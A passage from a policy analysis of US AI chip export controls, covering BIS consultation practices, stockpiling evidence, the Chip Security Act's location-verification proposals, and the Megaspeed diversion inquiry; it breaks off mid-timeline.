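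Broad questions reveal little about a future limit, so they give buyers little reason to rush to buy chips before it takes effect, but they also tend to get broad answers. Companies can usually send BIS a confidential version of their response along with a public one, but they still decide what to leave out of even the confidential version.

Confidential talks on a draft can be much more precise. An official might show a cloud company a draft definition, ask which of the company's data centres it would cover, and get an answer within days. Officials usually hold such talks with one company at a time, partly because the Federal Advisory Committee Act sets formal requirements for groups that give the government collective advice. But outsiders can't see which company asked for a change, and companies that weren't invited can't object to it.

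In 2025, many of these conversations stopped. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told employees in March to limit their contact with companies. A lawyer with semiconductor clients told Export Compliance Daily that BIS used to answer questions eventually, but "now, there's just radio silence". Timura and Toussaint, who advise exporters at the law firm Gibson Dunn, also say BIS curtailed staff contact with industry, but they think its new leaders may be more open to companies' proposals than any in a generation. If both points are right, large companies that can reach the Commerce Secretary still have influence, but small distributors have lost the licensing officers who used to answer their calls.

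### Comments and published answers

Anyone can comment on an interim final rule after it is published, typically for 60 days, but BIS is slow to respond. It answered some comments on the October 2022 rule a year later. It responded to some comments on the October 2023 rules in April 2024 and was still reviewing the rest in October 2024.

Meanwhile, companies have to obey rules they may not understand. GAO analysed BIS's summaries of 145 comments on the 2022 and 2023 rules, and interviewed companies and trade associations. One complaint was that two engineers could read the same provision in completely different ways. Some companies stopped exporting until they had worked out what the rules meant, so unclear drafting probably blocked some sales that BIS did not want to prevent. Companies told GAO they wanted BIS to return to issuing proposed rules and to talk to them more before publication.

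BIS can clear up smaller doubts by publishing answers to frequently asked questions, as it did after each of these rules. A company can ask privately, and everyone gets the same answer. The answers need to come quickly because exporters may have shipments waiting. In March 2025, two months after BIS issued the foundry rule, SIA was still asking for such answers in its comments on the rule.

A published answer can also cause trouble much later if companies build a business on it. In 2009, for example, BIS advised that its regulations did not cover cloud computing. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule contains "contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies remotely. An operator that followed BIS's advice for years may now have to defend doing so.

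### How much buyers stockpile when they have warning

GAO does not estimate how much stockpiling BIS has prevented by using interim final rules, but company accounts and trade figures give some idea of what buyers do when they are warned of a coming rule.

The Dutch controls on chipmaking equipment gave companies about six months' notice. The Netherlands announced its plans in March 2023, published the rule in June and began to enforce it in September. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8 per cent in the first quarter to 24 per cent in the second and 46 per cent in the third, according to the company's quarterly results. Total machine sales were about €5.3 billion in both the first and third quarters, so sales to China rose from roughly €0.4 billion to €2.4 billion. ASML said it was filling older Chinese orders because customers elsewhere had postponed theirs. That probably accounts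 for part of the increase, and many of the machines were older models that the rule didn't cover.

High-bandwidth memory is a less clear case. Reuters reported in August 2024 that Chinese companies were stockpiling it and had provided about 30 per cent of Samsung's revenue from this memory in the first half of the year. But the American plans leaked only around the middle of the year, so much of the buying came earlier, and some of it must have been ordinary demand or guesswork about what Washington would do.

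The government restricted Nvidia's H20 chip without notice, in a letter that arrived on 9 April 2025. In the quarter that ended on 27 April, Nvidia recorded $4.6 billion of H20 sales from before the letter and was unable to ship another $2.5 billion after it. The $16 billion of orders reported that spring implies a price of about $12,300 a chip, so the blocked shipments come to about 200,000 chips. If the government had instead proposed a rule with a 60-day comment period, Nvidia could have shipped most or all of them.

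| Restriction | Warning that buyers had | What they bought | Why the figure may mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| US controls on Huawei, 2019–20 | A year between its Entity List entry and a rule on foreign-made chips, then a 120-day grace period | Huawei's inventories rose from 97 billion to 167 billion yuan during 2019 | Includes finished goods and parts other than chips |
| Dutch controls on chipmaking tools, 2023 | About six months | ASML's quarterly machine sales to China rose by about €2 billion | Older orders and older models |
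| US controls on high-bandwidth memory, 2024 | A leak almost six months ahead | About 30 per cent of Samsung's sales of this memory in the first half of 2024 | Much of the buying came before the leak |
| Diffusion Rule, 2025 | 120 days | Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March, from $402 million a year earlier | Malaysia was also building data centres |
| H20 letter, 2025 | None officially | $4.6 billion of chips in the quarter, with $2.5 billion blocked | Buyers may have expected a restriction anyway |

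None of these figures isolates the effect of the warning, but together they make BIS's concern credible, because companies can ship billions of dollars' worth of equipment within a few months. The damage depends on how much sellers can deliver in that time and how long the goods stay useful. ASML could redirect machines that other customers had postponed, whereas a chip designer with no spare stock has to wait months for the foundry to make more. A lithography machine can print chips for decades, but an AI chip loses much of its value within several years.

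Officials can consult companies on a rule without giving buyers time to rush to buy chips before it takes effect. They could impose a temporary licence requirement at once and publish the permanent rule as a proposal, so that companies could still comment before officials committed to it. The temporary requirement would delay some harmless sales, so it would need a firm end date.

### The dispute over the Diffusion Rule

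The Diffusion Rule divided most of the world into groups of countries with different limits on chip imports. When BIS released it on 13 January 2025, a week before the change of president, officials and companies disagreed about how well industry had been consulted. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said her department had "taken pains" to consult industry and lawmakers. National security adviser Jake Sullivan said agencies had met repeatedly over eight months and considered companies' views each time. Nvidia said the rule was "drafted in secret", according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Officials Defend New AI Chip Controls, Say Trump Could Make Changes*. SIA complained of a lack of meaningful input, and the National Foreign Trade Council said BIS seemed to have bypassed standard procedure.

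William Reinsch, who ran the bureau in the 1990s and later represented companies, discussed the dispute in CSIS's *Process Fouls and Consultations*. He admitted that business "never believes consultation has been adequate", but he thought this complaint was more than routine because BIS had issued so many rules in the administration's last weeks. The disputed rule ran to about 160 pages, and he argued that rules this complex always contain mistakes, which companies soon find when they try to comply. He would have consulted more widely and left the decision to the next administration.

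Both sides may have been telling the truth. Officials could have heard companies' opinions many times without showing anyone the text or the proposed import caps, so a company that had explained its business to the White House for eight months might still have been surprised by the result. It is unclear from the officials' published remarks whether any company saw a draft.

One official justified the haste by telling reporters that American AI models were only six to 18 months ahead of China's, and that delay would lead to "significant stockpiling" of the kind Huawei had done before earlier controls. Yet BIS gave companies 120 days before most of the rule applied, which left buyers in countries such as Malaysia four months to stock up. That was a mistake if stockpiling there was a serious danger, and if it wasn't, BIS could have spent the same 120 days taking comments on a proposed rule.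 But the new administration could have ignored a proposal, whereas an interim final rule would take effect unless somebody stopped it.

The new administration stopped the rule two days before the deadline. Reinsch had expected the Biden administration's export rules to be hard to reverse quickly, so he was wrong about this one. But BIS took 18 months to repeal the text formally. Until then, the rule stayed in the regulations, though the bureau had promised not to enforce it. In May 2026, according to Miller & Chevalier (2026), BIS had to remind exporters that older requirements still applied, including licences for sales to companies with headquarters in China. The companies no longer faced a rule they disliked, but they had to plan data centres without knowing what would replace it.

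### The drafting of the November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) repealed the Diffusion Rule as part of its rule on remote access, which it said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed. The government had been openly divided over chip policy. *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) reported on 11 November that President Trump had approved curbs three times and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had stalled them. BIS released the remote-access rule four days later. The dispute may explain why officials outside the Commerce Department drafted the rule, although BIS gave no reason in its announcement. The announcement also did not mention any consultation with companies.

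The US Treasury took public comments twice, in 2023 and 2024, before its security restrictions on American investment in Chinese chips, quantum computing and AI took effect in January 2025. Investors could have used the warning to rush deals through, but the Treasury judged that it could wait.

Companies could comment on the remote access rule after it was published. Morrison Foerster reports that industry had expected some of the changes but not others. The firm advises companies to comment on the limit of 12 million TPP and on how the rule adds up computing across linked data centres. Officials could safely have discussed the meaning of "linked" before publication, because early notice of the definition would not have prompted stockpiling. They had better reason to keep the new licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries confidential, because importers there could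 have rushed to buy chips before it took effect.

Comments close about four weeks before data centres that already served restricted customers must have a licence, which leaves little time to correct a mistake in the rule. If BIS takes as long to respond as it did with the earlier chip rules, operators will have to restructure their business or turn customers away months before they learn whether the text will change. BIS may also have to get the Treasury and the National Security Council to agree to any technical correction.

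### Two older tests of closer involvement

The Pentagon gave industry a much larger role in 1976, when J. Fred Bucy, an executive at the chipmaker Texas Instruments, led a review of export controls for its Defense Science Board. The task force looked at airframes, jet engines, instruments and semiconductors. It concluded that the United States was paying too much attention to finished products and too little to the knowledge needed to make them. A country that buys a working chip factory and the training to run it can make its own chips rather than having to buy each one. The Bucy report therefore recommended strict control of design and manufacturing know-how and of the "keystone" equipment that a production line depends on, and lighter control of many products.

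This advice from industry suited companies that wanted to sell products abroad without creating competitors. It was also sound, and the 2022 controls on chipmaking tools follow much the same logic. But it was hard to turn into a usable rule. In the Export Administration Act of 1979, Congress told the Defense Department to list militarily critical technologies. The list grew to hundreds of pages, because specialists in each field could explain why their own technology mattered and had little reason to leave it out. Somebody in government still had to decide what to exclude. In 2006, Congress's auditors found that the list rarely informed export control decisions.

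In negotiated rulemaking, a US agency brings the affected parties together to agree on the text of a proposed rule before publishing it, in the hope of finishing sooner and avoiding lawsuits. Cary Coglianese, a legal scholar, tested whether it achieves these goals in *Assessing Consensus* (1997), mainly with rules from the Environmental Protection Agency. The negotiated rules took about 2.8 years on average, compared with about three years for the agency's other major rules. Opponents went to court over six of the 12 negotiated rules he examined, a higher rate than for the agency's rules in general.

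Philip Harter, a lawyer who helped develop the procedure, objected that some of the delays had nothing to do with the negotiations and that several of the lawsuits were minor. Agencies may also choose to negotiate the rules they expect to be contentious. Coglianese's results therefore don't prove that negotiation causes lawsuits, but they give officials little reason to expect negotiation to save time.

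Negotiation would help even less with chip rules. ECRA already exempts them from the usual court review of agency decisions, so there are fewer lawsuits to avoid. BIS also took only about six months to write the October 2022 rule. If it had instead negotiated for 2.8 years, starting the month Nvidia announced the H100, it would have finished in early 2025, when Nvidia was already shipping the next generation.

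## Requiring data that companies do not volunteer

Companies choose what to disclose in written comments and at advisory committee meetings. In these consultations, they may never volunteer some of the facts officials need most, such as which customer bought 2,000 chips and then resold them, because they could lose business or be prosecuted. Officials can also invite tips, make providing data a condition of a licence, require regular reports, inspect data centres or use features built into chips to verify their location. In early December 2026, Congress was close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would give the Commerce Department new powers to use the last three methods.

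### Voluntary tips

Companies that make controlled goods get inquiries from questionable buyers. William Reinsch, the former head of the bureau, wrote in his CSIS column that companies usually dismiss these inquiries because they know they could not get a licence. But officials could learn from an inquiry what a buyer is looking for, which suppliers it has approached and which intermediaries it uses.

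Tips require few resources and no new law, yet Reinsch spent years failing to interest officials or companies in a better system for reporting them. Officials told him they already had one, which he says is untrue. Companies wanted to ask their lawyers first. He expected the lawyers to demand that the Justice Department promise not to prosecute over anything the company reported, and he did not think the department would ever agree.

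The lawyers' concern would be reasonable, because a tip also records what the company knew. A distributor that reports a suspicious buyer in June may have to explain why it sold to the same buyer in March. A narrower promise might be enough to resolve the disagreement. Prosecutors could agree not to use the tip itself against the company that sent it, but remain free to use evidence they found elsewhere.

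Lawmakers have proposed a similar channel for cloud companies. IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026) reports that a bill introduced in June would let cloud providers voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries. These providers can see things that exporters can't, such as a newly founded company that suddenly needs thousands of chips. But voluntary reporting works best when a company has already decided to turn the business down. A small operator whose largest customer is a disguised Chinese developer would have the least reason to report, even though it would have the most to tell.

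### Licence conditions and reporting duties

Officials have more leverage when a company wants a licence, because they can refuse to grant one until they get the data. The Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), explains that exporters of controlled chips have no presumption that BIS will approve their applications. It therefore does not count a new condition for obtaining or keeping a licence as a mandate on business under the law that tracks the costs of such mandates. BIS already uses this leverage in its policy on H200-class chips, which requires applicants to report features such as memory capacity, but this gives it no data on sales that need no licence.

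A reporting duty can cover some of those sales. The November 2026 rule exempts US-headquartered companies in Malaysia and four other countries from its new country-based licence requirement. According to Morrison Foerster, whoever exports, re-exports or transfers chips under this exemption must report the transaction. For example, if a server maker shipped machines to a Microsoft data centre in Malaysia, BIS would learn of the shipment without processing a licence application.

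Other buyers in those five countries generally need a licence, so BIS should now learn of most lawful shipments there through either a licence application or a report. The reports should take little work to produce, since the exporter already has the invoice and the delivery address. They are less useful for finding smugglers, who are more likely to be brokers or small cloud businesses than foreign subsidiaries of large American companies. A delivery report also doesn't show who will rent the chips.

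The foundry rule also makes manufacturers collect data, because they need evidence to overcome its presumption that an advanced chip is a restricted processor. The presumption applies to packaging and testing companies as well as foundries, which is useful because each sees a different part of the product. The foundry knows the die, while the packaging company sees how many dies go into the finished part and whether high-bandwidth memory sits beside them. They may not know who will eventually buy the part.

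When chips are rented, the most important fact is often who is renting them. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* recommends that cloud providers verify their customers' identities, as banks must, and monitor high-risk AI work. The November 2026 rule makes these identity checks more urgent, because whether an exporter needs a licence can depend on who rents the chips.

Asking for company documents would not be enough. According to CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a smuggler can set up a shell company online within hours or days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators can take years to expose it. Cloud operators would do better to also check who pays the bill, where users log in from and whether a company of the customer's size could plausibly need so much computing.

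AI developers could report their own use of chips, but they don't want to reveal their code or training data. CNAS suggests that secure hardware could measure how much computing a developer had used and send only that figure. It says such hardware could help enforce rules like the reporting requirements in Executive Order 14110 on AI. Officials would get a figure they could check, but they would still need engineers to judge what a developer could do with that much computing.

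### Inspections

An inspector can visit a data centre and compare the serial numbers on a sample of its chips with the sales records. If a site should have 10,000 chips and 500 are missing, an inspector who checks 60 positions at random has about a 95 per cent chance of finding that at least one chip is missing. The chance that all 60 are present is 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6 per cent.

The method fails if the chips are moved after the inspection. CNAS describes a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped the chips to China. This appears to be the $120 million order that Nvidia's staff inspected. The chips were there during the inspection, so a more careful count would not have helped.

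Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticises the bill because one of the safeguards it allows is "periodic" audits, which a dishonest operator could prepare for. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, wants random or short-notice visits like those nuclear inspectors make. The word "periodic" doesn't rule these out, so the Commerce Department could require them in its regulations. A short, unexpected second visit would probably catch more smugglers than a longer first visit.

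Inspections need many more people than paperwork does. The Congressional Budget Office expects that BIS would need ten full-time employees to carry out the Chip Security Act, costing an average of $240,000 each per year and $12 million in total by 2031. Their tasks would include writing regulations, processing licence applications and identifying unlicensed exporters. The office did not list visits to foreign data centres, so companies or hired auditors would probably have to do most of the inspecting.

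### How a chip can prove where it is

Location verification could help officials check on chips between visits. It relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. In one common design, a check has five steps:

1. A company or government puts a trusted server at a known place, such as Singapore.
2. The server sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number with a secret digital key stored inside it and sends it back.
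4. The server checks the signature, which only that chip should be able to produce, and stops the clock.
5. Software converts the time into the greatest possible distance between the server and the chip.

The conversion is simple:

Maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply reaches Singapore after 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, the limit would be 1,500 kilometres. The chip therefore cannot be on the Chinese mainland or on Hainan, the nearest large Chinese island, which is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore.

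The calculation gives only the chip's approximate location, which could be in Singapore, Malaysia or western Indonesia. The chip is probably closer than 1,000 kilometres because network equipment and the chip itself used up some of the 10 milliseconds. CNAS considers this imprecision an advantage because officials can rule out China without learning exactly where a customer keeps its chips or what the chips are doing.

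A slow reply proves much less about a chip's location than a fast one. A reply that takes 30 milliseconds shows only that the chip is within 3,000 kilometres of the server. That range includes parts of southern China, but the chip could just as well be in Malaysia behind a slow connection. Officials should therefore treat a failed check as a reason to ask questions. Putting servers close to the data centres would reduce false alarms.

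Critics cited by CSIS argue that China could fool the check with artificial delays or with proxies and virtual private networks, which disguise where traffic comes from by routing it through another place. These methods can hide a chip's network address, but they cannot make a reply from Shenzhen reach Singapore sooner, so they could not make a smuggled chip pass the check, though they could make a legitimate chip fail it.

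Stealing the key would be a more serious attack. Someone who extracted it from a smuggled chip could put it in a small device near the Singapore server, and the device would answer for the chip. CNAS acknowledges that commercial security hardware usually isn't built to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access. But if every chip has its own key, the smuggler must repeat the attack for each one. That might not stop a government, but it would make smuggling slower and more expensive for a broker with thousands of chips to sell.

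The direct costs appear small. CSIS estimates that the software change would cost a company like Nvidia under $1 million, and that a worldwide network of 100 to 500 servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Based on Huang's figures, Nvidia shipped about 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips outside China through October 2025. If the network checked only a tenth of them, the higher estimate works out to about $18 per chip per year, for chips that cost $25,000 or more. CSIS notes that companies would also have to pay for audits and for staff to investigate failed checks.

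### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representative Bill Huizenga sponsored it in the House. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42–0 in March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), offered in June, would add another version to the annual defence policy bill.

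The bill became less demanding along the way:

| Provision | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First requirement | Location verification | Any of several mechanisms, as far as practicable | Any of several mechanisms, in line with Commerce's own recommendations |
| Deadline for it | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Reports of failed checks or tampering | Required within 180 days | Required within one year | Optional |
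| Study of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years |
| Stronger mechanisms after the study | Required if Commerce finds them appropriate | Optional | Optional |

Rehman assumes that lobbying, mainly by the Semiconductor Industry Association, lengthened the deadlines. There was also a practical argument for more time. According to CSIS, critics warned that major changes to a chip's design take two to three years to develop and test, so six months would have been far too short for any hardware change. That argument is weaker against the June version, which does not direct Commerce to require physical changes for location verification.

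Under the June version, Commerce could accept on-site audits, replies from the chips to a trusted server, or any other mechanism that gave it enough confidence. It could also accept regular statements from a US-headquartered company that all its chips were accounted for, provided the company kept continuous control of them, including their repair and disposal. Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies. For instance, it might let Microsoft vouch for its own data centres but require server checks for chips that a small reseller sold in Malaysia.

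If the June timetable became law in December 2026, Commerce would have to propose regulations within 270 days and impose the first requirement by December 2027. Stronger mechanisms could take until December 2030, because Commerce would have two years to finish its first study and two more to act on it. These are deadlines, and Rehman urges the department to move much faster.

The June version also does not direct Commerce to apply any of the requirements to chips inside the United States, so a smuggler could buy chips from an American distributor and ship them abroad without telling anyone. Designers might choose to put the same software on every chip to avoid maintaining two versions, but the bill would not require it.

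On 8 December, a senior House Republican released a defence bill that would require companies to track their chips, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). The Business Times reported that the bill included the Chip Security Act and expected Congress to pass it within days (*New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). The previous year, Nvidia had led a successful campaign, with White House support, to remove the GAIN AI Act from that year's defence bill.

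Nvidia had much less influence this time. Lawmakers had worked on the chip bills for months, but support grew after they learned of a relationship between Huang, who has since returned as Nvidia's chief executive, and a former Megaspeed executive. US officials accuse her of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Huang told Congress that he had not shared sensitive information. The scandal may have determined when the bill moved, but it does not affect whether chip tracking will work.

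### Whether tracking is practical and whether customers would accept it

The chip industry's public and private statements about tracking do not match. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the proposed mechanisms potentially infeasible. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that Nvidia representatives told Representative Bill Foster the company could do it; he recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster is a cosponsor of the bill and has nothing in writing from Nvidia, which did not respond to the magazine's questions.

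Reuters reported in 2025 that independent experts agreed with Foster that much of the necessary technology was already in Nvidia's chips. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the bill, points to working prototypes on H100s. It says chips already transmit data about their temperature and power use, so adding a location check would require little technical change. Trade associations want companies to validate the technology "at a global deployment scale" before the law requires it. The center replies that nobody can do that without first deploying it.

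A prototype in one laboratory leaves some questions unanswered, such as how often chips in thousands of different networks would fail the check by accident. Commerce could answer them by first applying the check to large shipments to a few high-risk countries, which the June version would allow.

Some data centres could not take part in server checks. CSIS notes that operators keep certain sites off the internet for security, and that large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once. A chip might therefore fail to respond because it is in storage. CSIS was writing about the 2025 version of the bill, and later versions partly address the objection by allowing audits and company statements instead. The June version also directs Commerce to allow reasonable time for repairs before requiring a report of a failed check.

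Critics cited by CSIS also warn that having chips report to an outside server could give hackers another way in. Commerce could limit the risk by letting the operator inspect the messages and confirm that they contain only the random number and the signature.

Both sides in the privacy debate cite the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency promoted in the 1990s, with a back door for officials to read private data. CSIS treats it as a warning, because foreign companies won customers by offering alternatives without the back door. CNAS contrasts it with the security module in Apple's iPhones, which blocks unauthorised software and also protects the owner's data. A server check is much closer to the iPhone module in what it reveals, but foreign buyers may not trust American assurances about this.

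China has already exploited this distrust. In July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20, citing American experts' claims that such chips could allow tracking or remote shutdown. Nvidia denied the allegation. China made this accusation even though Congress had not passed a tracking law, so dropping the Chip Security Act would not prevent similar ones, but passing it would make them easier to believe. CSIS adds that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying American F-35 fighter jets, partly over concerns that the US could control the jets through their software.

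Remote shutdown worries customers more than tracking does, and lawmakers have moved away from it. Foster's original plan in 2025 would have stopped unlicensed chips from starting up. The June 2026 version does not direct Commerce to require a "kill switch" or anything else that would hinder a chip's operation. But it orders a later study of ways to prevent unauthorised use, so foreign buyers might reasonably wonder what the next law will require.

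Huizenga also included a waiver in case customers turn to foreign chips. Commerce would study foreign competitors every year and could waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness, conflicted with national security and left a problem that its other export powers had failed to solve. It would have to send Congress a detailed quantitative analysis at least 30 days before issuing a waiver. For now, buyers have few alternatives in large quantities because Huawei produces far less AI computing power than Nvidia.

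### A record of exported chips

A failed location check is more useful if officials know who was supposed to have the chip. The June version would let Commerce keep a record of the location and current end-user of every covered chip sent abroad. Commerce could demand the information it needs for this record from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding, distributing or exporting the chips. This would bring together records that different companies now hold separately.

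With such a record, officials could notice when two data centres reported the same serial number or when a distributor had delivered more chips than its customers said they had received. Inspectors could also choose which chips to look for before arriving. Keeping the record is optional under the bill. Rehman wants Congress to make it compulsory because the record would help with enforcement now and could later help countries verify compliance with an international treaty.

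The Congressional Budget Office expects the total cost to stay below $214 million a year, the level at which the law on mandates treats costs to business as significant. It also expects companies to have the required information readily available, which seems right for a designer's sales records but optimistic for the current location of a chip that three companies have since resold. Commerce could keep the record up to date by making each seller report the next buyer. A smuggler would not report the sale, but the previous seller's report would show which company was last known to have the chip.

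Commerce would also have to define "end-user" for rented chips. If the term means the data centre's operator, the record will change slowly and be fairly easy to maintain, but it won't reveal a Chinese tenant. If it means the tenant, cloud companies may have to update the record every day. Officials could reasonably record the operator of each chip and ask separately for a list of the largest tenants at each site.

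### What makes companies willing to hand data over

A complete list of who owns AI chips abroad would be valuable to thieves, foreign spies and Nvidia's competitors. Huizenga's version would therefore apply the confidentiality section of the Export Control Reform Act, section 1761(h), to the new programme. Legal confidentiality protects companies only if the government also keeps the data secure. Commerce could reduce the damage from a leak by storing customers' names separately from serial numbers and locations, and by giving few employees access to both.

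Companies also care about what officials will do with the data. A designer that reports how a product is selling in China may fear that BIS will use the figures to set its next technical limit. BIS can't promise to ignore what it learns about hardware, because it needs that knowledge to write good rules. But it could tell companies in advance which offices will see the data, how long they will keep it and whether prosecutors can use it.

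In one respect, companies may find compulsory reporting easier to accept than voluntary reporting. If every seller has to collect the same facts, a careful seller no longer loses business to less careful competitors, and its sales staff can tell annoyed customers that the law requires the questions.

Officials can also offer incentives. The June version would have Commerce recommend more flexible export rules for countries where chips have approved security mechanisms. CSIS would go further by making verification voluntary and giving participating companies simpler access to American technology. A voluntary scheme would probably attract honest companies first, so Commerce would still need compulsory checks for buyers with a reason to stay out.

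Some companies may want to help but face conflicting laws. A data centre might operate in a country that forbids it to send customer information abroad. Huizenga's version requires Commerce to explain how its regulations would apply in such countries and to be flexible where necessary. A server check could fit those laws more easily than a customer list, because it need not include personal information.

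Competitors have further reasons not to share customer lists with each other, including the antitrust problems Neuffer raised about the GAIN AI Act. The June version would have Commerce ask the public how companies should exchange information securely. Each company could send its records only to Commerce, which would compare them. A server maker that is offered second-hand chips could then submit their serial numbers and learn whether anyone had reported them missing, without seeing who first bought them or what they paid.

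## Telling companies what the government knows

In May 2025, BIS asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that BIS suspected of diverting chips to China. The request gave Nvidia a reason to worry about its customer, but the government did not publicly restrict sales to Megaspeed until November 2026, about two years after it opened its inquiry. Congress wants to know what officials told Nvidia in the meantime.

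### What counts as a seller's knowledge

Many export rules apply only if the seller knows certain facts. Before November 2026, for example, a company could usually ship AI chips to a Malaysian data centre without a licence, but it needed one if it knew that the buyer would send them on to China. Two sellers could therefore make identical unlicensed shipments, and only the one that knew of the buyer's plan would break the law.

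Under US regulations, a seller "knows" a fact if it is certain of it or aware of a high probability that it is true. Officials can infer this awareness if the seller consciously disregarded facts it had or deliberately avoided learning them. Under general guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), however, exporters usually have no duty to check what a customer tells them unless there are warning signs. For AI chips, BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access goes further by requiring "robust due diligence" on customers.

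Information from officials can therefore change a seller's legal position. Suppose two in every 100 new cloud companies that order chips are fronts for smugglers. One warning sign, such as having no revenue, appears in 80 per cent of the fronts and 10 per cent of the honest companies. A seller that sees this sign should put the chance of a front at about 14 per cent. If BIS knows only of a second, unrelated sign that is equally strong, it should also put the chance at about 14 per cent. Once BIS tells the seller about the second sign, the seller should raise its estimate to about 57 per cent.

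A message from BIS also helps with sellers that would rather not investigate a profitable customer, because they can't plausibly deny having read it.

### Lists and letters

The Entity List is the most public way to warn sellers. Under the standard applied by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), officials can list a party only if they have "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that it is acting or may act against US security or foreign policy interests. Each entry gives the party's name, addresses and known aliases, but not the evidence. The list binds everyone who deals in goods under US jurisdiction, including foreign companies such as Taiwanese server makers and Malaysian distributors.

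BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the Entity List on 23 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) quotes the stated ground, a "significant risk" of involvement in diversion. BIS did not say that any diversion had taken place. It named several Megaspeed companies individually. Because it had suspended its rule on affiliates of listed parties, a seller could still have supplied a subsidiary if BIS had listed only the parent.

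A listing also warns companies that don't sell chips, such as data-centre operators. Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, reported that Malaysia was preparing an advisory for these operators, who might otherwise rent space to a listed company without realising it.

Listing a company alerts it, so a smuggler may move the business to a new shell company before investigators trace the chips. Listing a foreign company can also anger its government, and several US departments have to take part in the decision.

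An "is informed" letter is faster and more private. BIS tells a company that it needs a licence for a named item, customer or use, and the requirement applies immediately. The letter does not have to explain what officials have learned. BIS used such letters to restrict sales of Nvidia's and AMD's most advanced chips to China in August 2022, weeks before it released the first broad chip rule, and again for the H20 in April 2025.

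However, the letter binds only the company that gets it. If BIS had written to Nvidia about Megaspeed, a server maker with Nvidia chips in its warehouse could have kept selling to Megaspeed unless BIS wrote to it too. The letter also may not stay private, since a listed company may have to tell its shareholders about lost sales. Even if nobody discloses the letter, a buyer whose orders suddenly stop arriving may guess why.

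### Warning signs and briefings

BIS also publishes general warning signs, known as red flags. These include a customer with little or no business background and a buyer that turns down the installation and training that normally come with a product. In May 2025, BIS added signs for AI chips, including a data centre that can't confirm it has enough power and cooling to run them.

A seller that sees one of these signs has to resolve its doubts before shipping, though the signs don't identify a suspect or prohibit a sale. Officials have some reason to keep the most useful signs secret, because smugglers can read published signs and adapt.

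BIS can also send a company a "red flag" letter about a customer. The company must then look more closely before it sells that customer anything else, but the letter does not impose a licence requirement. Such letters are useful when officials have grounds to suspect a customer but too little evidence for a ban, and the seller may know something that clears them.

Officials can reveal the most in private briefings, including the route they think diverted chips are taking. Although a briefing doesn't formally restrict anything, a company that hears credible evidence of diversion may then have "knowledge" in the legal sense, so its next sale could be illegal. If officials brief the company only by phone, the two sides may later disagree about what was said.

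Officials can share intelligence in a classified briefing, but only with people who have a security clearance, and those people can't repeat it to the sales staff who take the orders. It may also be unclear who can attend. Nvidia's chief executive did not recall whether he had an active clearance, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026).

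Officials also lose control of what they share. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, said he gave Chinese companies BIS's proposed conditions for H200 sales, according to the committee's summary of his interview, though in this case he said he was helping the head of BIS.

### Who knew what about Megaspeed

The Commerce and Justice departments gave the US government's account in a joint statement, which the Department of Justice (2026) posted on 17 November. The Ministry of Home Affairs (2026) gave Singapore's account in *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang*. Alice Huang was Megaspeed's chief executive until August 2025 and is not related to Nvidia's Jensen Huang.

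Two House committees interviewed Teter under oath on 2 December. The main accounts of his testimony are the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026), written by the Republican majority, and EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026). *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, also covers his contact with BIS in August 2025. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) summarises a longer New York Times account that relied on unnamed officials.

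| Date | What happened | Who learned what | Whose account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opened an inquiry after its monitoring picked up suspicious activity | Commerce suspected diversion | US departments |
| Late 2024 | A US authority asked Nvidia for records about Megaspeed | Nvidia learned of official interest | Teter, who did not name the authority |
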